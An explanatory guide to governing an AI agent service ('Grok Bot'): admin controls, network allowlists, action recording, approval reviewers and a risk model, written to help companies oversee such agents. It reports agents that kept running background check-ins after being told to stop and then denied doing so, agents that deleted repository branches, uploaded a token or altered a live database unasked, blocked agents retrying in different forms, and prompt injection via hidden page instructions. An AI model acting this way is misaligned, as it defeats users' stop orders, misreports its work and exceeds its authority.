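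In the manager's Routine, her Bot leaves the budget alone if she doesn't answer, but when nobody is able to answer a Team Bot, it can act without the check that would have produced a card.

Slack can also expose private data less obviously, because a Team Bot in a channel can message the personal Bots of the teammate who mentioned it, and the reply goes to the same Slack thread. If the business owner from the earlier example asks a Team Bot for "the October numbers", it could pass the question to her finance Bot, and her colleagues would see the answer. She should tell the finance Bot never to send account details to another Bot or, more safely, keep her bank account on a separate Cursor user.

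### Stopping a Bot and checking its work

A direct message such as "Stop now" takes priority over a Bot's background work. xAI's *Grok Bot for Mobile* explains that the mobile app connects to the same Bots and conversations, so the user can send the message from her phone. She should send it as soon as something looks wrong and ask for an explanation afterwards.

Stopping the current job doesn't cancel a Routine's next run. To cancel future runs, the user has to pause the Routine in the Bot's details or turn off "Active" on their phone. If the Bot has already handed work to another Bot, the user should open that Bot's chat and stop it too. Pausing a Routine is better than deleting it while the user investigates, because they can still read its instruction and can't recover a Routine once it's deleted.

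Grok Bot may pause Routines on its own if the user has been away for a long time and doesn't answer when it asks whether to continue. xAI describes this as a way to control usage and doesn't say how long the absence must be, so the user shouldn't rely on it to stop a faulty Routine.

On the phone, each Routine has a history that lists runs as "Running", "Succeeded" or "Failed". Grok Bot keeps the latest 20 records, which cover four weeks for a weekday Routine but less than two hours for one that runs every five minutes, the shortest interval allowed. A run can finish without an error and still produce the wrong figures.

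The user therefore needs a more detailed report from the Bot than "done". For important work, xAI suggests asking it to separate facts from assumptions and to list completed actions, actions awaiting approval and open questions. Cursor also recommends asking for source links, timestamps and a short action log. A useful report for the manager would link to each campaign, give the time the Bot read the spending figure, and show the budget before and after any change. If a source was unavailable, the Bot should report that instead of using last week's data, and she can require this in the Routine's instruction.

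The Bot writes this log itself, so it can leave out a step or describe one incorrectly. The manager can compare the log with records that the Bot didn't write, such as the advertising platform's change history and the Sent folder in Gmail. Those records may not show whether she or the Bot took an action, but she will probably recognize a change she didn't make.

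## What a company can enforce, restrict and record

Without company controls, an employee can turn off Auto Review, sign a Bot in to any website and delete the Bot's conversation afterwards. A company on the Enterprise plan can prevent or record most of this. A company on the self-serve Teams plan can do much less, and it can't turn Grok Bot off.

### On by default for Teams, off for Enterprise

On Teams, every member can use Grok Bot without an administrator turning it on. If a firm bought Cursor Teams for its programmers before August, any of them can now use the agent and sign it in to the company's bank. On Enterprise, nobody can use Grok Bot until an administrator turns it on, either for everyone or for chosen groups. If the administrator later turns it off, members lose access but their cloud computers remain.

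Teams has two exceptions. Grok Bot stays off for teams on an old plan that charges by request, and for teams that use Privacy Mode (Legacy), an older setting that is incompatible with storing data in the cloud. A team that still uses that setting can therefore keep Grok Bot off by leaving the setting unchanged.

Since 12 October, new customers have bought team seats on The X Subscription, at the same prices as individuals. Cursor's *Plans and billing* says each of these seats includes Grok Bot, so a company can keep it from an employee only by not buying them a seat. SpaceXSI promises these teams "admin controls" without listing them. They are probably the same as those on the older Teams plan, but a buyer should check before signing.

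### What an administrator can set

These were the main controls on 12 November, according to SpaceXSI:

| Control | Plan | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enable Grok Bot | Enterprise | Off | Gives access to everyone or to chosen groups |
| Enforce Auto-review | Enterprise | Off | Stops members from turning Auto Review off |
| Auto-review rules | Enterprise | None | Adds "Ask first" and "Allow automatically" rules for every member's Bots |
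| Team Rules | Both | None | Gives all Bots instructions that members can't remove |
| Network Controls | Enterprise | Everything allowed | Limits what the cloud computers can reach |
| Execution on Local Computer | Both | Each member decides | Can require approval for every task on members' own machines, or forbid them all |
| Allow Sudo on Bot Computers | Enterprise | On | Lets Bots run commands as root on the cloud computer |
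| Cloud Agents | Both | On | Lets Bots hand coding jobs to agents on other computers |
| Bot sharing | Both | Everyone | Decides who may share a Bot with teammates |
| Allow Shared Logins | Both | Off | Lets a Team Bot's Managers share their own app logins with everyone who uses it |
| Public template sharing | Both | On for Teams, off for Enterprise | Lets members publish Bot configurations outside the company |

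A team's auto-review rules apply only when the enforcement switch, listed above them in the table, is on. An administrator who writes "Ask first before any payment" but forgets to turn on the switch gets no protection from that rule. SpaceXSI suggests "Ask first" rules for payments, email to people outside the company, changes to live software and the acceptance of legal terms.

Team Rules are only instructions to the Bot, such as "never move company data to personal accounts". The Bot can misunderstand them, and no second model applies them. On the Teams plan, they are the only behavioral rules an administrator can write for everyone.

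Enterprise customers can use setup scripts to install their own security software on the cloud computers. Root access matters most to companies that do this, because a Bot with root access could remove the software, by mistake or because a web page tricked it. Turning off root access affects existing computers only after they restart.

Administrators can also loosen a setting by accident. When an Enterprise administrator first enables Grok Bot, the setup screen offers to turn on Cloud Agents if they are off. Restricting Bot sharing to "Admins only" doesn't withdraw Bots that members have already shared. The administrator has to review those in a separate list, where they can change who has access or delete a Bot. They can also delete personal Bots there, but can't open them.

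Enterprise companies can set different rules for different groups, but except for the network policy, a group's settings can only loosen the company's. A company that wants to enforce Auto Review only for its finance department has to enforce it for everyone and then exempt the other groups. If someone in finance also belongs to an exempt group, the looser setting applies and that person can turn Auto Review off. Someone in several groups gets the strictest of those groups' network policies.

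### Why blocking an app leaves its website open

Administrators control connected apps and the cloud browser separately. If a company blocks the Google Drive app, members see it marked "Disabled by team admin". A Bot can still open Drive's website in the cloud browser and download the same files, as long as the member is signed in there.

Blocking the website requires Network Controls, which Teams administrators don't have, so they can block the app but not the site. An Enterprise administrator can allow everything, everything except a list of blocked sites, Cursor's default destinations plus the company's own list, or only the company's list and whatever the computer needs to run.

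An allowlist has the reverse gap. It controls traffic from the cloud computer, but Cursor's own servers make the calls to most connected apps, so those calls never pass through it. To cover them, the administrator has to turn on "Apply to MCP servers", which is off by default and appears only after they choose an allowlist. For a company that wants to keep Bots out of Google Drive, the combinations work like this:

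| Company's settings | Drive app | Drive website |
|---|---|---|
| App blocked, no network policy | Closed | Open |
| App permitted, allowlist without Google | Open | Closed |
| The same allowlist, with "Apply to MCP servers" on | Closed | Closed |
| App blocked, allowlist without Google | Closed | Closed |

The companies' documentation first mentions the switch in late October. Anyone who set up an allowlist before then should check whether it is on.

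Before turning on the list of allowed servers, the administrator has to add the servers that each permitted app uses, or those apps stop working. The list can't separate apps that share a server. According to xAI, Outlook, OneDrive and Microsoft Teams all send requests to the same Microsoft server, so a company that wants Outlook without OneDrive also has to block OneDrive in its app settings.

An allowlist also can't distinguish a company account from a personal one. If the company allows Gmail's website, a Bot signed in to an employee's private Gmail can send company files there. A Team Rule and an "Ask first" rule for external email help prevent this, but both depend on a model's judgment.

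Blocking individual sites is easier than maintaining an allowlist, and is a newer option than the other modes. Blocking also applies to connected apps, without needing the extra switch, but only if the app's server is on a blocked site. Apps often use a different address from their website, so blocking the website may not block the app. A company and its groups can block a combined total of 50 sites.

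xAI calls this blocking "best effort, not a security boundary". Grok Bot compares site names, so a request to a server's numeric address gets through, as do some encrypted connections. Search results can still list pages from a blocked site. Blocking even one site also stops the page-fetching tool from running scripts on any page, so pages that need scripts may come back empty. An allowlist is the better choice for confidential data, and a block list is enough to keep Bots off a few distracting or unreliable websites.

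### What a company can reconstruct afterwards

Cursor keeps two kinds of record for Enterprise customers. Audit logs cover changes to the service, such as who signed in, created a Bot, edited a Routine or reset a computer. Action Recording, which is off by default, covers what the Bots did. Its records never appear on the Audit Log page.

Suppose the marketing manager's Bot runs its 8:00 Routine and raises a campaign's budget from $900 to $9,000 on the advertising website. Her employer has turned on every kind of recording. An investigator would have these sources:

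| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Who created the Routine, and later edits to it | The run itself |
| Action Recording | That the Routine ran, which pages the browser opened, how long the Bot used the screen and how many actions it took | The screenshots, the clicks and the figure it typed |
| Conversation export | The manager's messages and the Bot's final answers | What happened on the page |
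| Advertising platform's history | The old and new budgets and the time of the change | Whether the manager or her Bot made it |

The investigator could work out most of what happened by matching the times, but only the advertising platform would have the figures. If that platform kept no history, Cursor's records would show that the Bot spent four minutes on a campaign page, but not what it changed there. The records might not even identify the campaign, because Cursor removes the part of a page's address after the question mark, where many websites put the campaign's number.

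Action Recording is more useful for commands, whose text it keeps after removing passwords and keys. It also records what allowed each tool call, which can be a person, Auto Review, a company's security check or nothing, according to Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export*. An administrator could search for calls that nothing checked to find Bots running without Auto Review.

For connected apps, the basic record includes the tool's name and whether the call succeeded. In Cursor's example of Jira, a program for tracking work, a reviewer can see that a Bot moved a ticket, but not which ticket or where it went. To record those details, the company must turn on the export of conversation content and then a separate option for tool calls. The record then also includes up to 8 kilobytes of what the Bot sent and up to 8 kilobytes of what came back. This option covers apps that Cursor's servers call, but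 not the browser or the Bot's other built-in tools.

With the fuller export, the company collects its employees' conversations with their Bots. Cursor's software removes passwords and personal details only where it recognizes them, so some may remain. A firm that wants this evidence should tell its staff that it collects their conversations and limit who can read them.

Cursor keeps Action Recording data for 90 days in an internal store. To receive the records, a company has to connect its own collector, a program that gathers logs, through OpenTelemetry Export. Cursor doesn't send records from before the company connected the collector. A company that turns on recording but waits for an incident before connecting a collector may have to ask Cursor for help with the records of that incident.

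A company may also need to save its audit logs. In June, before Grok Bot launched, the log-analysis company Elastic wrote that customers could retrieve only the last 30 days of logs through Cursor's programming interface. On request, Cursor could also deliver them continuously to the customer's own storage. The logs cover successful sign-ins but not failed ones, according to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*.

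By 12 November, Enterprise administrators could also have Grok Bot delete old data automatically:

- Bots, with their conversations and memories, after 60 to 365 days without a message
- a member's computer and its files, after 30 to 365 days without a message to any of that person's Bots
- messages and attachments, once they are 30 to 365 days old

All three settings are off by default. A Bot's owner gets an email 30 days before deletion and can keep the Bot by messaging it, but nobody gets a warning before messages are deleted. Deleting messages after 30 days limits what a thief could steal, but it also removes the clearest account of what an employee asked for. If the company investigates a mistake two months later, it may be able to see that the Bot did something but not why.

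### Whose name appears in other systems

A Bot has no identity of its own and acts as the signed-in member. xAI presents this as a security benefit, because a Bot can't have more access than its user and "every action stays attributable to a named member". The company also has no extra machine accounts to manage.

This identifies the person responsible for the account, but not who acted. The advertising platform shows the manager's name beside the $9,000 budget whether she or her Bot typed the figure. She could be blamed for a change she never saw, or she could blame the Bot for her own. Cursor's own audit log labels a change made by a Bot during its owner's turn as "Bot:" followed by the owner's email address, but other companies' systems have no such label.

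An administrator can sometimes use the network address to tell whether the Bot or the manager made the budget change. Cursor's account team can supply the list of addresses that the cloud computers share. If the change came from a listed address, it came from the manager's cloud computer, and the Bot probably made it unless she was doing a Takeover at the time. This method doesn't work if she routes the Bot's traffic through her own desktop. Enterprise administrators can forbid such routing, which is worth doing unless employees need it for websites that block cloud computers.

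Connected apps that the company manages centrally are an exception, because they can use a service account. The other system's log then shows that software made the change, though it may no longer show which employee asked for it. The company would need its own Action Recording records to identify the employee. For a database that many Bots update, a service account is still better than logging changes under the names of employees who may not have made them.

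### Checking text before the model receives it

Enterprise customers can connect a security server that checks each request before Grok Bot sends it to a language model. Cursor calls these checks inference hooks, and they are still in beta. The server, which may belong to the customer or a security vendor, receives the user's messages and the material the Bot has gathered, such as web pages and app results, then allows or denies the request.

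If the manager's Bot opens a page with hidden instructions, the server could recognize them and stop the request before the model reads them. It could also stop a Bot from sending customers' medical details to a model provider. New hooks start in "Shadow mode", which records the server's denials in the audit log but doesn't block anyone. This lets the company find false alarms before they interrupt people's work.

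Inference hooks don't check actions. If the server allows an ordinary request and the Bot then clicks the wrong button, the hooks won't stop the click. They are a useful addition to Auto Review, but not a replacement for it.

### Stopping the computer and removing access

When an Enterprise administrator terminates a member's cloud computer, all of that member's running Bots stop. The disk keeps its files and browser sessions, and the member's next session starts a new computer with the same disk. Termination can therefore stop a Bot that is doing damage, but it doesn't revoke anyone's access.

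Suppose an employee leaves on bad terms. The administrator needs to take these steps:

1. Remove the employee from the team, or turn off Grok Bot for their group.
2. Revoke their sessions in the company's identity provider.
3. Change the passwords of shared accounts that don't use the company's single sign-on, and revoke the connected apps' access in each service.
4. Terminate the computer to stop any work still running, and delete it once the company has saved the files it needs.

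A separate delete command removes the computer and its stored files. A third command, "Recreate", gives the member a computer with the latest software and keeps the files and logins. In late October, only administrators of a whole organization could use these controls, but Enterprise team administrators can now terminate computers too.

After removing someone from a team, the administrator should check the audit log to see what happened to their access. Cursor doesn't cancel their personal API keys, and it keeps their sessions valid if they still belong to another team in the same organization.

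Teams administrators can remove a member but can't terminate or delete the member's computer, which belongs to the person's Cursor account, not the team. A former employee who has linked a personal SuperGrok subscription to that account may be able to keep using the computer, with the company's files still on it. In that case, the second and third steps matter even more, because they are the company's main way to cut off the accounts.

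### What the certifications cover

Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, holds two certifications from the auditing firm Schellman that include Grok Bot in their scope. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how Anysphere manages information security across the organization, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it governs the AI it builds and operates. Neither certifies that Auto Review catches harmful actions or that a particular customer has chosen safe settings.

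SpaceXSI also advertises "SOC 2 compliance" for teams on The X Subscription. A SOC 2 report is an auditor's assessment of a service provider's controls, and it applies only to the systems within its scope. xAI lists the two ISO certifications for Grok Bot but doesn't mention SOC 2, so a buyer who needs SOC 2 coverage should ask whether the report covers Grok Bot.

### Two setups for a 40-person firm

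At $30 each, the lowest price on The X Subscription, 40 team seats cost $1,200 a month. Assuming they come with the Teams controls, the administrator could set up Grok Bot like this:

1. Require single sign-on for all members.
2. Block every connected app the firm doesn't need.
3. Set local execution to "Never allow", and turn off Cloud Agents and public template sharing.
4. Limit Bot sharing to administrators and leave shared logins off.
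5. Add a few Team Rules, and ask each employee to keep Auto Review on and write an "Ask first" rule for payments.
6. Give Bots accounts with limited permissions wherever the service offers them.

The fifth step depends on 40 people following instructions, and the administrator can't check whether they did. Outside monitoring software could help, but Runlayer, which sells such software, tells customers without Enterprise to repeat the installation for each member. This firm would need to do it 40 times. The administrator also couldn't turn off the root access that might let a Bot remove the software.

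Cursor doesn't publish a price for Enterprise. On that plan, the firm could keep the same restrictions and add these:

1. Enable Grok Bot for a pilot group of perhaps ten people.
2. Enforce Auto Review, then add team "Ask first" rules for payments, external email and legal terms.
3. Allow only approved websites, turn on "Apply to MCP servers" and lock the policy so that no group can loosen it.
4. Turn off root access and routing through employees' desktops.
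5. Turn on Action Recording and connect a collector before the pilot begins.
6. Run inference hooks in Shadow mode if the firm already has a suitable security server.

| Risk | With the Teams setup | With the Enterprise setup |
|---|---|---|
| An employee turns Auto Review off | Remains | Prevented, unless a group is exempt |
| Auto Review allows a harmful action | Remains | Remains |
| A Bot sends company data to an unapproved website | Remains | Largely prevented |
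| A Bot sends company data to a personal account on an approved website | Remains | Remains, though an "Ask first" rule may catch it |
| One Bot uses another's files or logins on the same person's computer | Remains | Remains |
| The firm can't establish what a Bot did | Remains, apart from chats and other systems' logs | Smaller, but work on screen leaves few details |
| A former employee's cloud computer still holds company files | Remains | Prevented if the administrator deletes it |

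The Teams setup is reasonable for a design studio whose Bots research public websites and draft social media posts. An accounting firm with clients' tax records should not use Grok Bot on Teams, because a single employee could turn off Auto Review and the firm would have no independent record of what the Bot did next. Enterprise would deal with both problems, but the firm should still keep Bots out of any system where one wrong click could file a tax return.

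## What tests show about agents that ask before acting

Grok Bot's approvals can fail if Auto Review lets a harmful action run without asking, or if it asks and the user approves the action anyway. The companies' guides to Grok Bot give no rate for either failure. The available evidence comes from outside researchers, who have found weaknesses in the product, and from coding agents that use similar reviewers.

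### Findings about Grok Bot

One of SpaceXSI's own figures involves human approval, but it measures speed. *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) describes a support Bot that finds the customers affected by an outage and closes their tickets together. On 18 September it cleared 204 tickets in about ten minutes, after a support engineer reviewed and approved the batch. Previously, staff would have answered them one by one over several hours, or sent a bulk reply with much less control over who received it.

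An engineer who spent all ten minutes reading would have less than three seconds per ticket. If 1% of the tickets didn't belong in such a batch, a single click would approve wrong answers to about two customers.

Developers often publish a model card, which reports how a model performed in tests. A card for a Grok model would cover only part of what Grok Bot does, because outside models do some of the work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that Musk said on 7 October these models would include the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. A model card also can't show how often Auto Review would catch that model's mistakes.

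Two security companies reported problems in November. Ido Hoorvitch of NewCore found that Bots start background check-ins that use connected apps, continue them after the user tells them to stop, and later deny having done anything, according to Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026). SpaceXSI didn't respond to the site's requests for comment. NewCore reported the behavior on 4 November, and eight days later a "proactive messages" switch appeared in Cursor's dashboard. Team administrators can use it to turn off the check-ins, which are on by default.

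Bots still asked before changing anything in an app, so NewCore's finding is mainly about Bots reading data. That matters because a Bot has to read private data before it can leak it, as one did with Shane Mac's finances. The finding also weakens two pieces of advice in the product's guides. "Stop now" may end a job without preventing the next check-in, and a Bot's account of its work may omit check-ins, which Ubergizmo says leave no record in the chat. A user without access to the switch can disconnect any app she doesn't want a Bot to read without being asked.

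The other company, Profero, reported that one malicious instruction could give an attacker full control of the server a Bot works on, according to Kahan's *Three Israeli studies, a string of failures* (2026), a Hebrew article on the news site Ynet. Profero says it reported the problem on 24 August and got no substantive answer for more than 75 days, while Grok Bot's developer released over 240 updates. Profero found eight weaknesses in all, according to Walla's *Danger* (2026), also in Hebrew.

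It isn't clear whether "the server" means one user's cloud computer or the physical machine that several customers share. Kahan says an attacker could take over, for example, the user's email and calendar, which would be possible from the cloud computer alone. Either way, approval cards would help little after a takeover, because an attacker who controls the computer may no longer need the Bot to propose anything. A company considering Grok Bot should ask SpaceXSI whether it has fixed each of the eight weaknesses.

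### What similar reviewers judge

OpenAI added a comparable reviewer to Codex, its coding agent, in April. Users previously had to choose between a mode that often asked for approval and one that gave the agent full access. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the new mode keeps the agent in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and has a second agent approve or deny any action that would reach outside the sandbox. They say the mode has made OpenAI more confident about running long tasks internally when nobody is available to answer.

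Cursor's code editor also narrows down what its reviewer has to judge. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, each command, call to an outside tool or web fetch goes through three checks:

1. If the action is on the user's list of allowed actions, it runs immediately.
2. If it can run in a sandbox, it runs there with limits on files and network access.
3. Otherwise, a language model considers the action, the user's current request and her instructions. It then allows the action, tells the agent to try another approach or asks the user.

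Because of this order, the editor's 4% block rate covers only the actions the model reviewed, so the model blocked less than 4% of all the agent's actions.

The figure is a poor guide to Grok Bot. Auto Review's block rate could be lower because it may review many routine actions that the editor would have let through at the first two steps. But it also has to judge clicks on websites, which could raise the rate. A sandbox wouldn't help much with those clicks, because they can take effect outside the cloud computer. For example, the marketing manager's budget changes on the advertising platform as soon as the Bot presses "Save".

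Anthropic's internal incident log includes the kind of mistake that such reviewers need to catch. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager models that took initiative the user hadn't intended.

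No attacker was involved in these cases, so defenses against prompt injection wouldn't have prevented them. They are also hard to catch for a reviewer that compares each action with the user's request, because an overeager action is usually related to what the user wanted. Grok Bot probably has the same problem. If the manager asks a Bot to "clean up" her campaigns, a reviewer could reasonably accept either pausing an old campaign or deleting it.

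### Whether people check

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* gives indirect evidence about how often people check an agent's work. It covers 230 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents made and projects accepted between 7 May and 5 June 2026. The projects belonged to organizations or had at least ten stars (GitHub bookmarks). A person other than the author reviewed 55.7% of the changes.

The share of changes with a human reviewer ranged from 87.5% for Cursor's agent to 33.3% for Anthropic's Claude Code. The median time before a project accepted a change ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. With 230 changes divided among six agents, these differences may be due more to the projects in the sample than to the agents.

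The study doesn't show how many changes went unread, since the person who requested the work may have checked it before accepting it. It also doesn't measure whether reviewers noticed mistakes. Grok Bot users can't skip an approval card in the same way, because the action doesn't run until someone answers. But that person is normally the one who requested the work, so a card rarely adds a review by a second person, which is what the study counted.

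If Cursor is right that frequent prompts make people careless, the number of cards also affects how well a user checks each one.

### Working out the risk

A simple calculation shows how the errors combine. The inputs below are illustrative, not measurements of Grok Bot:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Actions that Bots propose in a day | 500 |
| p | Share of those actions that are harmful | 0.2% |
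| m | Share of harmful actions that Auto Review misses | 15% |
| f | Share of harmless actions that produce a card anyway | 1% |
| a | Share of harmful cards that the user wrongly approves | 30% |

The two results are:

- Harmful actions that run = Np[m + (1 − m)a]
- Cards = N[(1 − p)f + p(1 − m)]

With these inputs, Bots propose an average of one harmful action a day. Auto Review misses 15% of these actions and sends the other 85% to the user, who wrongly approves 30% of those. About 0.4 harmful actions therefore go ahead each day (0.15 missed plus 0.255 wrongly approved), or 12 in a 30-day month. The user gets about six cards a day, five of them for harmless actions.

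In this example, more harm gets past the user than past Auto Review. A perfect reviewer would reduce the total only from 0.4 to 0.3, whereas a user who never approved a harmful card would reduce it to 0.15. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Harmful actions that run per day | Cards per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 5.8 |
| Auto Review misses half as many harmful actions | 0.35 | 5.9 |
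| The user wrongly approves half as many harmful cards | 0.28 | 5.8 |
| Bots propose half as many harmful actions | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| Auto Review raises half as many false alarms | 0.41 | 3.3 |
| The user turns Auto Review off | 1.00 | 0 |

Halving the number of harmful proposals helps most because it doesn't rely on anyone catching them. Accounts with limited permissions have a similar effect.

### When more cards make things worse

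If Grok Bot asked about every action, Auto Review could no longer miss anything, but the user would get 500 cards a day, or about one a minute during an eight-hour workday. If she approved more than about 40% of the harmful actions, more harm would get through than in the first example, which had six cards.

The same problem can arise with a reviewer that is only somewhat more cautious. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful actions instead of 15%, but raises false alarms on 4% of harmless ones. The user now gets about 21 cards a day. If she reads them as carefully as before, the number of harmful actions that get through falls to about 0.34 a day. If the extra cards tire her and she wrongly approves half of the harmful actions she is asked about, it rises to about 0.53. The more cautious reviewer gives worse results than the less cautious one once she wrongly approves more than about 37% of them.

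The editor's 4% block rate is the only measured rate that fits this calculation. At that rate, 500 actions a day would produce 20 blocks, compared with six cards in the first example. Not every block interrupts the user, so there would probably be fewer than 20 cards, but six a day could still be too low.

A better reviewer may also help less than the formula implies. The additional harmful actions it catches are likely to be subtle, such as an email to an address that is one letter off from the correct one. The user is more likely to miss these too, so her wrong-approval rate could rise even if she is just as careful as before.

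### Work that nobody is watching

With the same inputs, if a Routine runs overnight and all its cards expire, the only harmful actions to go through would be the 0.15 a day that Auto Review misses. About five harmless actions a day would also be blocked.

In the same example, a Team Bot running without Auto Review would let through one harmful action a day, nearly seven times as many as with Auto Review.

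The calculation also treats each action as a separate event, but a Bot that Auto Review stops may try again in a slightly different way. In Cursor's repeated test of its editor, described earlier, the reviewer allowed one action six times out of ten. If such an action were harmful and the agent tried it twice, there would be an 84% chance that the reviewer allowed it at least once, assuming the two decisions were independent.

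An attacker can also try many times. If a hidden instruction had a 1% chance of getting past every defense, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate per attempt is therefore not enough to make a Bot safe with an inbox that anyone can write to.

The formula also counts every harmful action equally. A duplicated spreadsheet row takes a minute to fix, while a budget of $9,000 instead of $900 could cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. If one in ten harmful actions were that serious, the first example would produce a serious one about every 25 days. This is a reason to reserve "Ask first" rules for actions with large or permanent effects, and to set spending limits that still apply if both the reviewer and the user make a mistake.

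### Replacing the guesses with measurements

An Enterprise customer can measure some of these inputs with Action Recording.

The share of cards that people approve is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of how carefully they read. In the first example, a user who made no mistakes would approve about 85% of her cards, because most of them are false alarms. A user who wrongly approved 30% of the harmful ones would approve about 90%. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the two figures would be 98.3% and 98.8%, so a company could hardly tell the two users apart.

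A company would learn more from test cases with known right answers, run on dummy accounts where a mistake does no damage. For example, it could ask a Bot to prepare an email but not send it, then see whether Auto Review stops an attempt to send it. To test people, it could tell staff to expect tests, then include a few approval cards with the wrong recipient or amount.

If Auto Review catches all 20 harmful actions in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 different cases without a miss. The company would also have to repeat the tests regularly, because the model behind a Bot can change.
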